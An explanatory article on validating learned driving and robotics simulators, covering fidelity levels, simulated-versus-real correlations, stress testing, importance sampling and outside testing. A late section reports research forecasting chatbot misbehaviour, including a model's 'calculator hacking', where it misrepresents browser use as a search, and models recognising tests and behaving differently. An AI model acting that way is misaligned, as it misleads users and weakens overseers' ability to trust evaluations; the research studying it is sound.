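|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Nothing about the driving model | The video looks realistic and stays stable over time |
| L1: action-robust | The simulated world responds to the driving model's actions | Different commands lead to correspondingly different videos |
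| L2: envelope-declared | Results are valid within declared conditions and up to a declared length of run | Reactions match real behaviour within the declared range, errors stay bounded up to the declared length, and a detector refuses inputs from outside the range |
| L3: failure-attributable | A given failure came from the simulator, or from the driving model | Known signs of simulator failure, and a procedure for separating the two causes that uses real failure data |
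| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the declared range, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

A simulator whose brakes work half as well as they should would still meet L1, because braking and not braking lead to different videos. Only L2 and higher levels require the simulator to agree with the real world.

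The refusal detector in L2 is hard to build because the boundary of a learned simulator's range is statistical. That range depends on the simulator's training data, unlike a car's operational design domain, which engineers choose. Oefinger and colleagues suggest two tools for finding the boundary, but both have gaps.

One check is to train several simulators and stop the simulation when their predictions diverge. However, simulators trained on data from the same careful drivers may all make the same wrong prediction, such as that a lorry will get out of the way.

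The other is conformal prediction. Engineers score, say, 1,000 normal inputs for strangeness and set a limit that only 1% of them exceed. New inputs of the same kind will then exceed it about 1% of the time, which keeps false alarms rare. But the detector can still miss a strange input that happens to get an ordinary score. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general protocol for reliable detection exists yet.

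*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for driving world models, shows why L3 matters. It ran existing driving models in generated worlds, and in almost all of these worlds the car crashed or drifted off the road. The benchmark counts these failures against the world models, and no world model it tested did well on every measure. But one of the driving models was UniAD, which also did badly in CARLA, so it may have caused some of the crashes itself. To separate the causes, testers would have to run the same driving model on similar routes in a simulator they already trust.

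*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution from robotics. It tested models that control robot arms inside a video world model, where a robot may pick up the right object and then fail to put it down because the object has vanished from the video. GPT-4o checked for such glitches in the view from the robot's wrist camera, where most of them appear, and judged progress from two fixed cameras. It scored each run from 0 to 5, so the robot kept credit for whatever it had achieved before the glitch.

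A simulator glitch can also cause an undeserved pass. If an obstacle vanishes, the car can't hit it, and nobody investigates because the run looks like a success. Testers therefore need to inspect a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

The five levels are only a proposal. Oefinger and colleagues derived them from first principles and by analogy with methods for classical simulators, and they haven't yet shown that the order is right or that the five levels together are enough. Their experiment covers L0, L1 and one part of L2. They did not test a refusal detector, a way to assign blame, or agreement with real results.

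### A better-looking simulator that follows commands less well

The experiment compared Vista, from 2024, with Epona, from 2025. Both are open models that generate driving video for a commanded path.

For L0, the researchers used the Fréchet video distance. A network turns every video into a list of numbers, and each collection of videos then has a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. The distance between the real and the generated collection is

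|μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A low value means that the generated collection resembles the real one. The commands don't appear anywhere in this formula. If someone shuffled the generated videos so that every command to curve left came with a curve to the right, the collection would be the same and so would the distance.

For L1, each model generated 400 videos, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. A separate network estimated the manoeuvre and path in each video. On real videos, this network gets about 94% of the manoeuvres right, and its paths are off by 0.77 metres on average.

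| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video distance from real footage (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Video distance, version more sensitive to motion | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Commanded manoeuvre followed | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded position | 8% | 28% |
| Usable horizon | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produces better-looking video, but Epona follows commands better, so someone who chose a simulator by its looks would pick the wrong one for testing a driving model. Both models pass L1 because they match the command more often than random manoeuvres would, which is 12.5% of the time. Epona passes even though it gets the manoeuvre wrong in almost half of the videos.

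The two models' video distances differ by only about 5%, although the more motion-sensitive version of the metric separates them clearly. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers scored Vista videos that others had released but generated Epona's themselves, which required converting the commands into its format. One pair of models is enough to prove that visual quality and command-following can diverge, but not to show how often they do. Both models are also fairly old.

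The usable horizon is the longest run over which the average distance from the commanded path stays within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American lane. This is rather generous because the figure averages over the whole run. If the error grows steadily, the error at the end is about twice the average, or a full lane width, though some of it will be along the road and not across it. The figure is also an average over 400 videos, many of which do worse. It compares the video with the command, not with how a real car would have moved, so it doesn't establish L2.

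Even so, neither horizon is long enough for the stationary-vehicle test. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake after half a second and then decelerates at 4 m/s² needs about four seconds to stop. Both models also followed start and stop commands poorly, and the test depends on those commands.

### How well simulated results have matched real ones

At L4, testers compare simulated results directly with real ones. The most relevant evidence for driving comes from Xiaomi, which ran six versions of its own driving model in the learned simulator and compared the results with tests in real vehicles. The correlation was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, and Xiaomi's team reports that the six versions ranked in the same order in the simulator as in the road tests.

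The team doesn't explain the minus signs. Presumably only the magnitudes matter, because a higher number is better on one scale and worse on the other, for example if one counts errors and the other counts kilometres between errors.

A correlation of 0.88 sounds impressive, but six versions are very few. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval starts by converting the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

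which gives 1.376 for r = 0.88. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.577 for n = 6. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z from 0.244 to 2.507, and converting back gives correlations from 0.24 to 0.99. The true relationship could be almost perfect or quite weak. For late braking, the same calculation gives 0.09 to 0.98.

The matching order is better evidence of some relationship. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match would be unlikely to happen by luck. But a company's driving models usually improve from one version to the next, and a simulator could get the order right just by scoring newer versions higher. Xiaomi also gives these two results as examples but gives none for other kinds of error.

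The evidence from robotics is stronger. Jeon, Ye and colleagues ran eight robot control models 4,186 times in their simulator and compared the scores with a leaderboard of real trials. The correlation was 0.989, and the same calculation gives an interval from 0.94 to 0.998. The rank correlation was 0.970, and it fell to 0.922 when they replaced the 0-to-5 scores with pass or fail. The evaluation took 100 hours on one data-centre chip, which costs far less than thousands of trials with real robots.

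When they edited the starting images so that the robots appeared to be in places such as a spacecraft or a mine tunnel, the correlation was still 0.970. The ranking therefore held when the scenery changed in the simulator. But the real trials took place in ordinary surroundings, so the result can't show how the robots would perform in a real mine.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, also found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, such as putting a mug on a plate. But on three of the four, the robots tended to score slightly higher in simulation than in reality. Every trial began from one of 20 starting positions that resembled the simulator's training data, so the agreement may be worse from other positions.

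Other simulators missed the real success rates by much more. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Inertial Video World Models*, had four versions of a robot control model open and close drawers in five learned simulators. On average, the simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 15.1 percentage points in the researchers' own simulator, 20.6 in WorldGym, 29.0 in Vid2World, 31.7 in RLVR-World and 42.1 in DriftWorld. The real rates came from earlier trials by other researchers, so the starting conditions weren't matched run by run.

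Gao and colleagues stress that their simulator still ranked the four versions correctly, with success rates of 13.9%, 55.6%, 58.3% and 69.4%. Each version had only 36 runs, so the middle two differ by a single success. The simulator clearly separates the weakest version from the others, but the order of the other three could easily be due to chance.

I would be cautious about applying the robotics results to cars. A robot arm can knock over mugs without doing much harm, and Wang, Syed and colleagues trained their simulator on about 600 episodes of free play per task. Nobody can collect free-play recordings of real cars in traffic, so a driving simulator is likely to have a much larger action-coverage gap.

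### A correct ranking can hide a wrong failure rate

Suppose a simulator produces exactly half the real number of collisions for every driving model. These figures are made up:

| Driving model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real collisions per 100,000 km | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulated collisions per 100,000 km | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation is 1, so an engineer can correctly pick the best model from the simulation results. But if the release limit is 3 collisions per 100,000 kilometres, models D, E and F all pass in simulation, although only F should.

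A correlation doesn't detect this kind of error because it stays the same when all the simulated values are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. This is a weakness in L4 as Oefinger and colleagues define it, since they ask for a correlation as evidence. A correlation is enough for choosing between two versions of a driving model, but a developer who wants to use a simulated failure rate in a release decision must also measure how far the rate is from the real one, in which direction, and whether the gap is similar for different driving models.

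This is feasible for robots because they fail often enough that a few dozen real trials give a usable success rate. An error of 15 percentage points is tolerable when the real rates range from about 10% to 70%, but it is far too large for an event that happens once in several hundred thousand kilometres. Serious car crashes are so rare that a developer may have no real rate to compare with before release.

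Xiaomi's solution was to compare more frequent errors. This is sensible, but a simulator could reproduce late braking well and still get crashes wrong, because crashes involve the extreme actions that are missing from the training data.

### A simulator that is right for one driver and wrong for the next

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving model itself. They worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and wrote before today's learned simulators existed, but their argument applies to any traffic simulator.

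1. Suppose a driving model has an accident rate of p in reality and p̂ in the simulator, and engineers have somehow shown that the two differ by less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹).
2. The developer then replaces the driving model. With a probability of 10⁻⁸, the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident.
3. The old model never did this, so the validation never checked how simulated drivers respond to it. They may well carry on as if nothing had happened.
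4. The simulator then misses an accident rate that is ten times the permitted error, although its result for the old model was excellent.

The argument is correct that no test with one driving model can guarantee that a simulator is accurate for every other model.

The best reply I know of comes from the coverage argument of Oefinger and colleagues, although they don't discuss the 2017 paper. A simulator's results should apply to a new driving model to the extent that engineers have already checked the actions it takes in similar situations. If an update changes only how the car merges onto motorways, most of the earlier validation still applies. An odd action comes from the driving model, so the simulation records it even if the simulated drivers ignore it. A detector for unfamiliar actions can flag it, and engineers can then try it on a test track.

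If the odd action has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a detector that catches more than 90% of cases brings the unnoticed risk below 10⁻⁹. But the car would have to drive about 300 million simulated hours for a 95% chance that the action occurs even once. The action might also depend on a camera image that the simulator never generates, in which case no amount of simulation would reveal it. The reply therefore works well for changes in behaviour that are common enough to show up in simulation, but poorly for the extremely rare ones that worried Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

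Road testing has this problem too. The same researchers estimate that supporting a claim of one fatality per billion hours would take 30 billion miles of driving, and they note that changing a single line of the planning code would mean starting again. A simulator at least lets the developer repeat the old tests cheaply.

Training a driving model in the simulator makes the objection stronger, because training pushes the model towards whatever the simulator rewards, including the simulator's mistakes, as comma.ai found with its older simulator. Xiaomi reports that training in its world model cut collisions to 4 in 1,000 test scenes, from 12 for the best baseline. The test scenes also ran in the world model, so some of the improvement may be skill at driving in that particular simulator. Only a test elsewhere could rule that out.

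### How other road users react

The other vehicles in a simulator can be wrong even when the ego vehicle moves perfectly. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, group driving world models by what responds to the ego vehicle's actions:

- In replay-constrained models, every vehicle follows a fixed path, including the ego vehicle. Only the camera's viewpoint can change.
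- In ego-responsive models, the ego vehicle moves by its own actions and the others still follow fixed paths.
- In traffic-reactive models, the other vehicles also respond to the ego vehicle.

An ego-responsive model is good enough for testing whether a car stops for a parked lorry, but it is misleading for a merge because the other cars follow fixed paths and won't slow down to let anyone in. The driving model may then fail the test for a manoeuvre that would be fine among real drivers.

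Simulated vehicles can also help the driving model too much by overreacting. Hu and colleagues ran 288 difficult scenarios with Alpamayo-1.5 as the driver and compared the other vehicles' reactions with those in real recordings. In World Engine, the best earlier simulator they tested, vehicles started to react at about the right time but about twice as hard, with a median peak acceleration or braking of 4.7 m/s², compared with 2.3 m/s² in the recordings.

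A simulator in which every car brakes hard by default makes a reckless driving model look safe. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out 15 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 10 m/s faster. If the car behind brakes at 4.7 m/s², it needs a gap of 10²/(2 × 4.7), or about 11 metres, to match the ego vehicle's speed, so it avoids a collision. At 2.3 m/s² it needs about 22 metres and hits the ego vehicle. A real driver would often brake harder than usual to avoid the crash, but not always in time.

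Another simulator, RealEngine, had the opposite fault of making vehicles too cautious. They slowed down in 73% of their reactions, compared with 46% in the recordings, and covered 27% less distance. A driving model tested there would encounter few assertive drivers.

Hu and colleagues found that imitating human drivers isn't enough, because recorded traffic only contains responses to human drivers. Their simulated vehicles, trained on such recordings, also braked too often (66% of reactions) once Alpamayo-1.5, which drives differently, was driving among them. When they continued the training in closed loop, with a driving model that responded to the rendered images, braking fell to 50% of reactions, and the strength of the reactions became much more realistic.

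The argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that if engineers adjust the traffic until it behaves realistically around one driving model, they have to check it again with the next one. The improved simulator also still produces too many collisions. They involved 9.7% of the other vehicles, compared with 3.5% in the recordings, though any overlap between the boxes drawn around two vehicles counted as a collision.

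Small visual details, such as brake lights and indicators, can matter too. Many simulators show these lights exactly as recorded, or as a fixed colour. When Hu and colleagues made the lights match what each vehicle was about to do, Alpamayo-1.5's path changed by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of the scenarios, and openpilot's did in 22%. In the scenarios where the lights changed the images that Alpamayo-1.5 received, its path changed two thirds of the time, by an average of 0.77 metres. A test without working brake lights therefore leaves out information that the driving model uses, though the researchers don't say whether Alpamayo-1.5 drove more safely with the corrected lights.

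### A checklist for testers

A team should be able to complete these steps before it counts a learned simulator's results as evidence. The steps also apply to simulators that generate rare scenarios for other companies' driving systems.

1. Write down what the simulator is for, and the range of conditions and driving mistakes it has to cover.

2. Start several runs from the same moment and change only the action. The car should brake gently in one, brake hard in another and keep its speed in a third. Compare the stopping distances with measurements from a real car. In the run without braking, the car must hit the obstacle.

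3. Set the maximum length of a run from the worst cases, not the average. If a test needs four seconds and the simulator is reliable for three, use another simulator.

4. Compare the other road users with recordings. Check when they react, how hard they brake, how often they give way, and whether their lights match their movements.

5. Make the simulator refuse to give a result outside its declared range. Test the detector with inputs that are deliberately too strange, and count how many it misses. A refused run is neither a pass nor a failure. If the team quietly drops such runs, the most dangerous ones may disappear from the results, so it should report their number and repeat those scenarios on a test track.

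6. Review a random sample of passes and failures, and decide whether the driving model or the simulator was responsible for each. Look especially for obstacles that vanish, shrink or move out of the way.

7. Run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track with several driving models. Include some bad ones, such as a model that never brakes for stationary objects, because a simulator that can't fail them is useless. Report the correlation with its interval, and report separately how far the simulated failure rates are from the real ones. Anyone who later combines simulated and road data will need that second figure.

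8. Keep some test scenarios in a simulator that played no part in training the driving model.

9. Recheck after either model changes. When the driving model changes, compare its actions with those already checked, and repeat steps 2, 4 and 7 wherever it does something new. When the simulator changes, repeat all the steps, and run the old driving models again to see whether their results still match what those models did on the track.

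## Generating rare situations and testing other systems in them

Once a team knows where its simulator is reliable, it has to decide which situations to test there. Copying ordinary traffic would waste most of the effort. XPeng's *X-World 1.6* (2026), a report on the Chinese carmaker's own simulator, notes that lane keeping and steady cruising dominate recordings of real driving. A broken-down lorry blocking the road may appear once in millions of kilometres, or never, so testers have to create such situations.

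### Altering, describing and placing

Recording a drive and changing part of it is the method that stays closest to reality. X-World 1.6 generates video for seven cameras at once and takes the buildings, kerbs and road layout from a recorded place. Engineers can then change the other vehicles, the traffic lights and the markings on the road. For example, they can run the same left turn many times with oncoming cars at different distances. However, XPeng reports that the model can lose track of parts of the scene that stay hidden for a long time.

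*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models on real scenes with hazards edited in, and measures how they react as well as whether they crash. The researchers also used the edited scenes to train the part of one model, ReCogDrive, that generates its actions. The model learned to brake for hazards, including new kinds of object and hazards in unedited footage, and its ordinary driving got only slightly worse. The result on unedited footage is encouraging, because a model that had only learned to spot editing artefacts would have failed there.

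Testers can also describe a situation in words, such as heavy snow at dusk, and have a video model generate it. This is quick, and a language model can write thousands of descriptions. However, *SPHINX* (2026) points out that the dangerous situations a language model describes may not match the weaknesses of the driving model being tested. Generating many plausible emergencies is of little use if the car already handles them all.

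A more precise option is to place each road user by hand and specify its path. *Fail2Drive* (2026) provides a toolbox for this in the CARLA simulator, and pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one so that testers can compare the two. But manual design is laborious, and Gong, Zhang and colleagues write in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) that it doesn't scale, while automatic searches for crashes often produce road users who behave unrealistically. Their model learns to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones that still look like real traffic.

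### Searching for the most likely crash

Adaptive stress testing is a search method that deals with unrealistic behaviour by preferring likely failures. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a system that prevents aircraft collisions, and Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road. A typical version of the pedestrian test works like this:

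1. Testers define the failure, here a collision with the pedestrian. They also list what the search may disturb, such as the pedestrian's speed and the error in the car's estimate of the pedestrian's position, and give each disturbance a probability.
2. The search program picks a disturbance for the first time step. The simulator applies it and the driving model responds as usual. The program doesn't need to know how the driving model works inside.
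3. This repeats until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out.
4. The program scores the run by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the disturbances. A run without a collision also gets a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts how the program picks disturbances, so that later runs score higher. It tends to find near misses first, then collisions, then more likely collisions.

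Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely route to a crash gets the best score. Suppose one crash requires a single sensor error with a probability of one in a million, and another requires three errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The scores are ln(0.000001) = −13.8 and 3 × ln(0.05) = −9.0. The second crash is 125 times as likely, so the search ranks it higher even though it requires more errors.

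Lee also describes a variant that looks for situations where one system fails and another doesn't. This is useful after an update, when engineers most want to know what the new version does worse.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the basic method tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a pedestrian running into the side of the car, and to keep finding the same type of crash. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider range of useful failures.

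Most early demonstrations used simple driving models, but *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests on a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing and a second method based on diffusion models both found rare failures that random testing had missed. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise that many of the failures shared, which are more useful to engineers than unrelated crashes, and replayed those patterns in other scenarios.

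### Turning failures into a failure rate

When a search is designed to find crashes, the number it finds, say 500, doesn't measure how often the car would crash in normal use. Random testing would measure this rate directly, but it is slow. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot that fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. On average, testers would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

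Importance sampling is a way around this. Testers make dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality, then give each run a weight to correct for this. If a condition has probability p in ordinary driving and q in the test, its weight is W = p/q. The estimated failure rate over N runs is

(W₁f₁ + W₂f₂ + … + W_N f_N) / N

where f is 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 if it didn't.

In a hypothetical example, testers simulate 10,000 runs, each of which is one drive down a street lined with parked cars.

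| Situation | Share of ordinary drives (p) | Share of test runs (q) | Weight (p/q) | Test runs | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 98.9% | 20% | 4.945 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone steps out, dry road | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 4,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Someone steps out, icy road | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 4,000 | 800 | 2 |

The car crashed in 840 of the 10,000 test runs. The weighted total is 3, so the estimated crash rate in ordinary driving is 3 in 10,000. In 10,000 random runs, the car would have crashed about three times, too few for a good estimate. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a million random runs.

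The estimate depends heavily on p, which testers can't get from the simulator and must estimate from real street data. If people step out on icy roads twice as often as the testers assumed, the rate is 5 in 10,000.

The first row, normal driving with no crashes, could also hide a serious fault. A single crash there would have counted as almost 5 and raised the estimate from 3 to about 8 in 10,000. If the car crashes once in every 2,000 such drives, there is a 37% chance that 2,000 test runs contain no crash. Testers who concentrate on exotic hazards can therefore miss a fault in normal driving that matters more than all those hazards combined. Weighting also can't correct for situations they leave out of the tests entirely.

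Long runs cause another difficulty, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If a search doubles the probability of ten disturbances in a row, the run's weight is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1/1,000. With hundreds of steps, the weights can differ so much that a few runs determine the whole estimate.

Subset simulation avoids some of this by splitting a rare event into more common stages. Suppose the car comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian in 1 of 10 runs, within 1 metre in 1 of 10 of those, and hits the pedestrian in 1 of 10 of those. The crash rate is then 1 in 1,000, and testers can estimate each stage with fairly few runs. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods with people from industry, said they already use similar techniques. They said the main limitation is that a realistic traffic scene has a very large number of variables.

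### What Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA offer

Three developers have described large world models that generate rare driving situations. In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which is adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3. James reports that Wayve's GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator built on NVIDIA's Cosmos video model and trained further on 21,000 hours of driving.

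| | Output | What testers can control |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model | Camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements) | The car's actions, road layout, traffic signals, other road users, and weather or whole scenes in words |
| GAIA-3 | Driving video | Dangerous what-if changes, the visual conditions, and the vehicle and its sensor layout |
| OmniDreams | Video from up to four cameras in real time | The first image, a text prompt, a map with lanes and boxes for road users, and the car's actions |

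Waymo's demonstrations of its simulator include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. Engineers can also take a recorded drive in which the car yielded and check whether it could safely have gone ahead. The model can also use ordinary dashcam footage to simulate what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how closely these simulations match reality. The company may have them, but outsiders can't judge the simulator's accuracy from the videos.

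Wayve has published slightly more. According to James, the company's early studies found that tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real driving, and the share of synthetic tests Wayve had to reject fell by a factor of five. The article doesn't give a correlation, the number of tests or a definition of a rejected test. A lower rejection rate is useful to Wayve, but it can't show whether the remaining tests give correct results. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate generative world models for safety evaluation, which may fill this gap.

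NVIDIA has released the code and weights of OmniDreams, along with much more evidence. The AlpaSim software tracks the car's position and sends OmniDreams an updated map at every step.

If someone edits an unusual object, such as a cow, into the first image but the map has no box for it, OmniDreams gets contradictory information and the video develops glitches. To address this, NVIDIA trained a version with some moving objects' boxes missing, so that it learned to continue an object's motion from the images alone. Inserted animals then move plausibly, but that is a fairly weak standard for testing whether a car can avoid them.

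To check whether OmniDreams gives useful test results, NVIDIA ran four driving models through the same 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec, its older simulator, which reconstructs recorded scenes. Both simulators ranked the four models in the same order. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for evaluating driving models.

The test does not fully support that conclusion. NuRec, the reference, is itself a simulator. Three of the four driving models were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to guess. NVIDIA also counted crashes only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. NuRec is most reliable there, so it is a sensible reference. But OmniDreams is attractive mainly because its images stay realistic further away, so the comparison leaves out the region that matters most to testers. Quality also declines during a run. The video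 distance from real footage rises from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 after fifteen.

XPeng tried a different kind of check, which more developers should copy. It took known failures of its driving model and asked reviewers to compare how faithfully X-World 1.6 and version 1.0 reproduced them. Version 1.6 was more faithful in 19% of cases, about equal in 77.4% and less faithful in 3.6%. XPeng doesn't report how often either version reproduces a failure.

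### What a generated elephant can tell a tester

Waymo's demonstrations also include a video of an elephant, which shows that the simulator can generate something its fleet has probably never met. If Waymo's driving software hits the simulated elephant, engineers can treat the failure as a lead, look for the cause, and try something similar with a large dummy on a test track.

A safe response is harder to interpret. We can't convert it into a failure rate, because the model generates an elephant whenever someone asks for one, and p is unknown. A real elephant might also move differently, or its skin might reflect the lidar differently, so the run is one success under conditions that nobody has compared with reality. A hundred more elephants from the same model would add variety, but they could all share the same mistake.

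### Letting outsiders test

The strongest argument for simulation is that it lets researchers run routine tests that they couldn't run on real roads. A university can't send an experimental car through a thousand busy junctions, and it would be unethical to use real pedestrians to check whether a model brakes for them. A small team can do both in an afternoon in CARLA or AlpaSim. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* adds that world models could lower the cost of high-quality simulation, the same benefit that Sasso and colleagues hoped for in their grid-world study.

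Outside testers have already found faults this way. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Southeast University in China and the carmaker Chery, tested six released driving models on 269 turns from three simulators built from real recordings. Four of the models have scores on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM, where their plans succeeded in 86% to 95% of turns. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average, while the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

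The team then investigated why. The same model often passed a turn from one starting position and failed it from another, although the two drives looked alike until the car entered the junction. Turning the car by 4 degrees at that point made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres almost never mattered. Rotating the models' plans to correct the car's heading rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, but the same corrections in random directions rescued only three. This diagnosis is specific enough to be very useful to a developer, and the researchers reached it without having built any of the six models.

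Small teams can also use simulation to improve a driving model. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested comma.ai's openpilot on 433 scenes in AlpaSim. It scored zero on 247 of them, mostly because it left the road or its route. That doesn't make the product defective, since openpilot isn't meant to turn at junctions. Retraining 5% of its parameters took about 36 hours on a single graphics card, including the simulated driving, and reduced the number of zero scores to about 35. The retrained model came third in an NVIDIA competition.

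KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model with only 68 million parameters that beat both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The lab trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, and published the code, the data and more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones. To avoid a weakness much like the one that Cercola and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5, KE:SAI gives the model the car's speed only after it has learned to interpret images. (The training data did include about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped.)

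Organisations can also exchange driving scenarios through the Safety Pool database, which the University of Warwick runs. They can test systems on these scenarios and use the results to inform regulation. A regulator could use such a collection to test every company's system on the same scenarios.

Outsiders can only test what developers release. Anyone can download Alpamayo, but the software that drives Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis is private. Independent testers can use open simulators, but they still need the company's cooperation or a legal right to run its driving model in one. Computing power is another barrier. OmniDreams used 16 of NVIDIA's data-centre chips to generate four camera views at high speed, which is beyond most university departments.

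### Predicting how a chatbot will misbehave

The same idea works for systems that don't drive. OpenAI wanted to know how often a new chatbot would misbehave once millions of people used it. Traditional safety tests can't give this rate directly because, like a search for crashes, they look for difficult cases on purpose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

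1. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before.
4. Another model counted how often each known kind occurred, and this became the forecast.
5. After the release, the team counted again in real conversations and compared the results.

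This is like putting a new driver into thousands of real situations to make one decision in each. The user never responds to the new reply. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. The main test covered kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

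The forecast rates also correlated with the real ones at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates would not change from the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Developers most need a warning about those changes, so the method still seems well worth using.

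Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The audit would still have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

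Tools make simulation much harder. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and the results depend on the state of other computers. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another language model invent the tools' responses. When a third model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The third model then chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart. This seems to solve the problem for coding agents inside OpenAI, where the team had complete records of the code, but it may be harder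 elsewhere.

Realism also matters because models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. A detector built from GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real conversations.

Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. Forecasts based on old public conversations from the WildChat dataset were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's private data. An independent tester could therefore roughly estimate which problems are common without access to a company's records.

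A sample of conversations will still usually miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, which is importance sampling again. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) similarly alter a model's weights so that it produces a rare output more often, then correct the count. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion. Their models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the method is still unproven on leading chatbots, which are far larger.

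### The price of convenient tests

Developers soon start optimising their models for a popular simulator. In the *LaWanle* study, five driving models, including the team's own, had a "home" benchmark on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed 64% of the turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two. On the one benchmark that was not home to any model, none of the six released models passed more than 41%. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as cameras that resemble those in a model's training data. But whatever the cause, a buyer or regulator who saw only the home score would greatly overestimate the model's ability.

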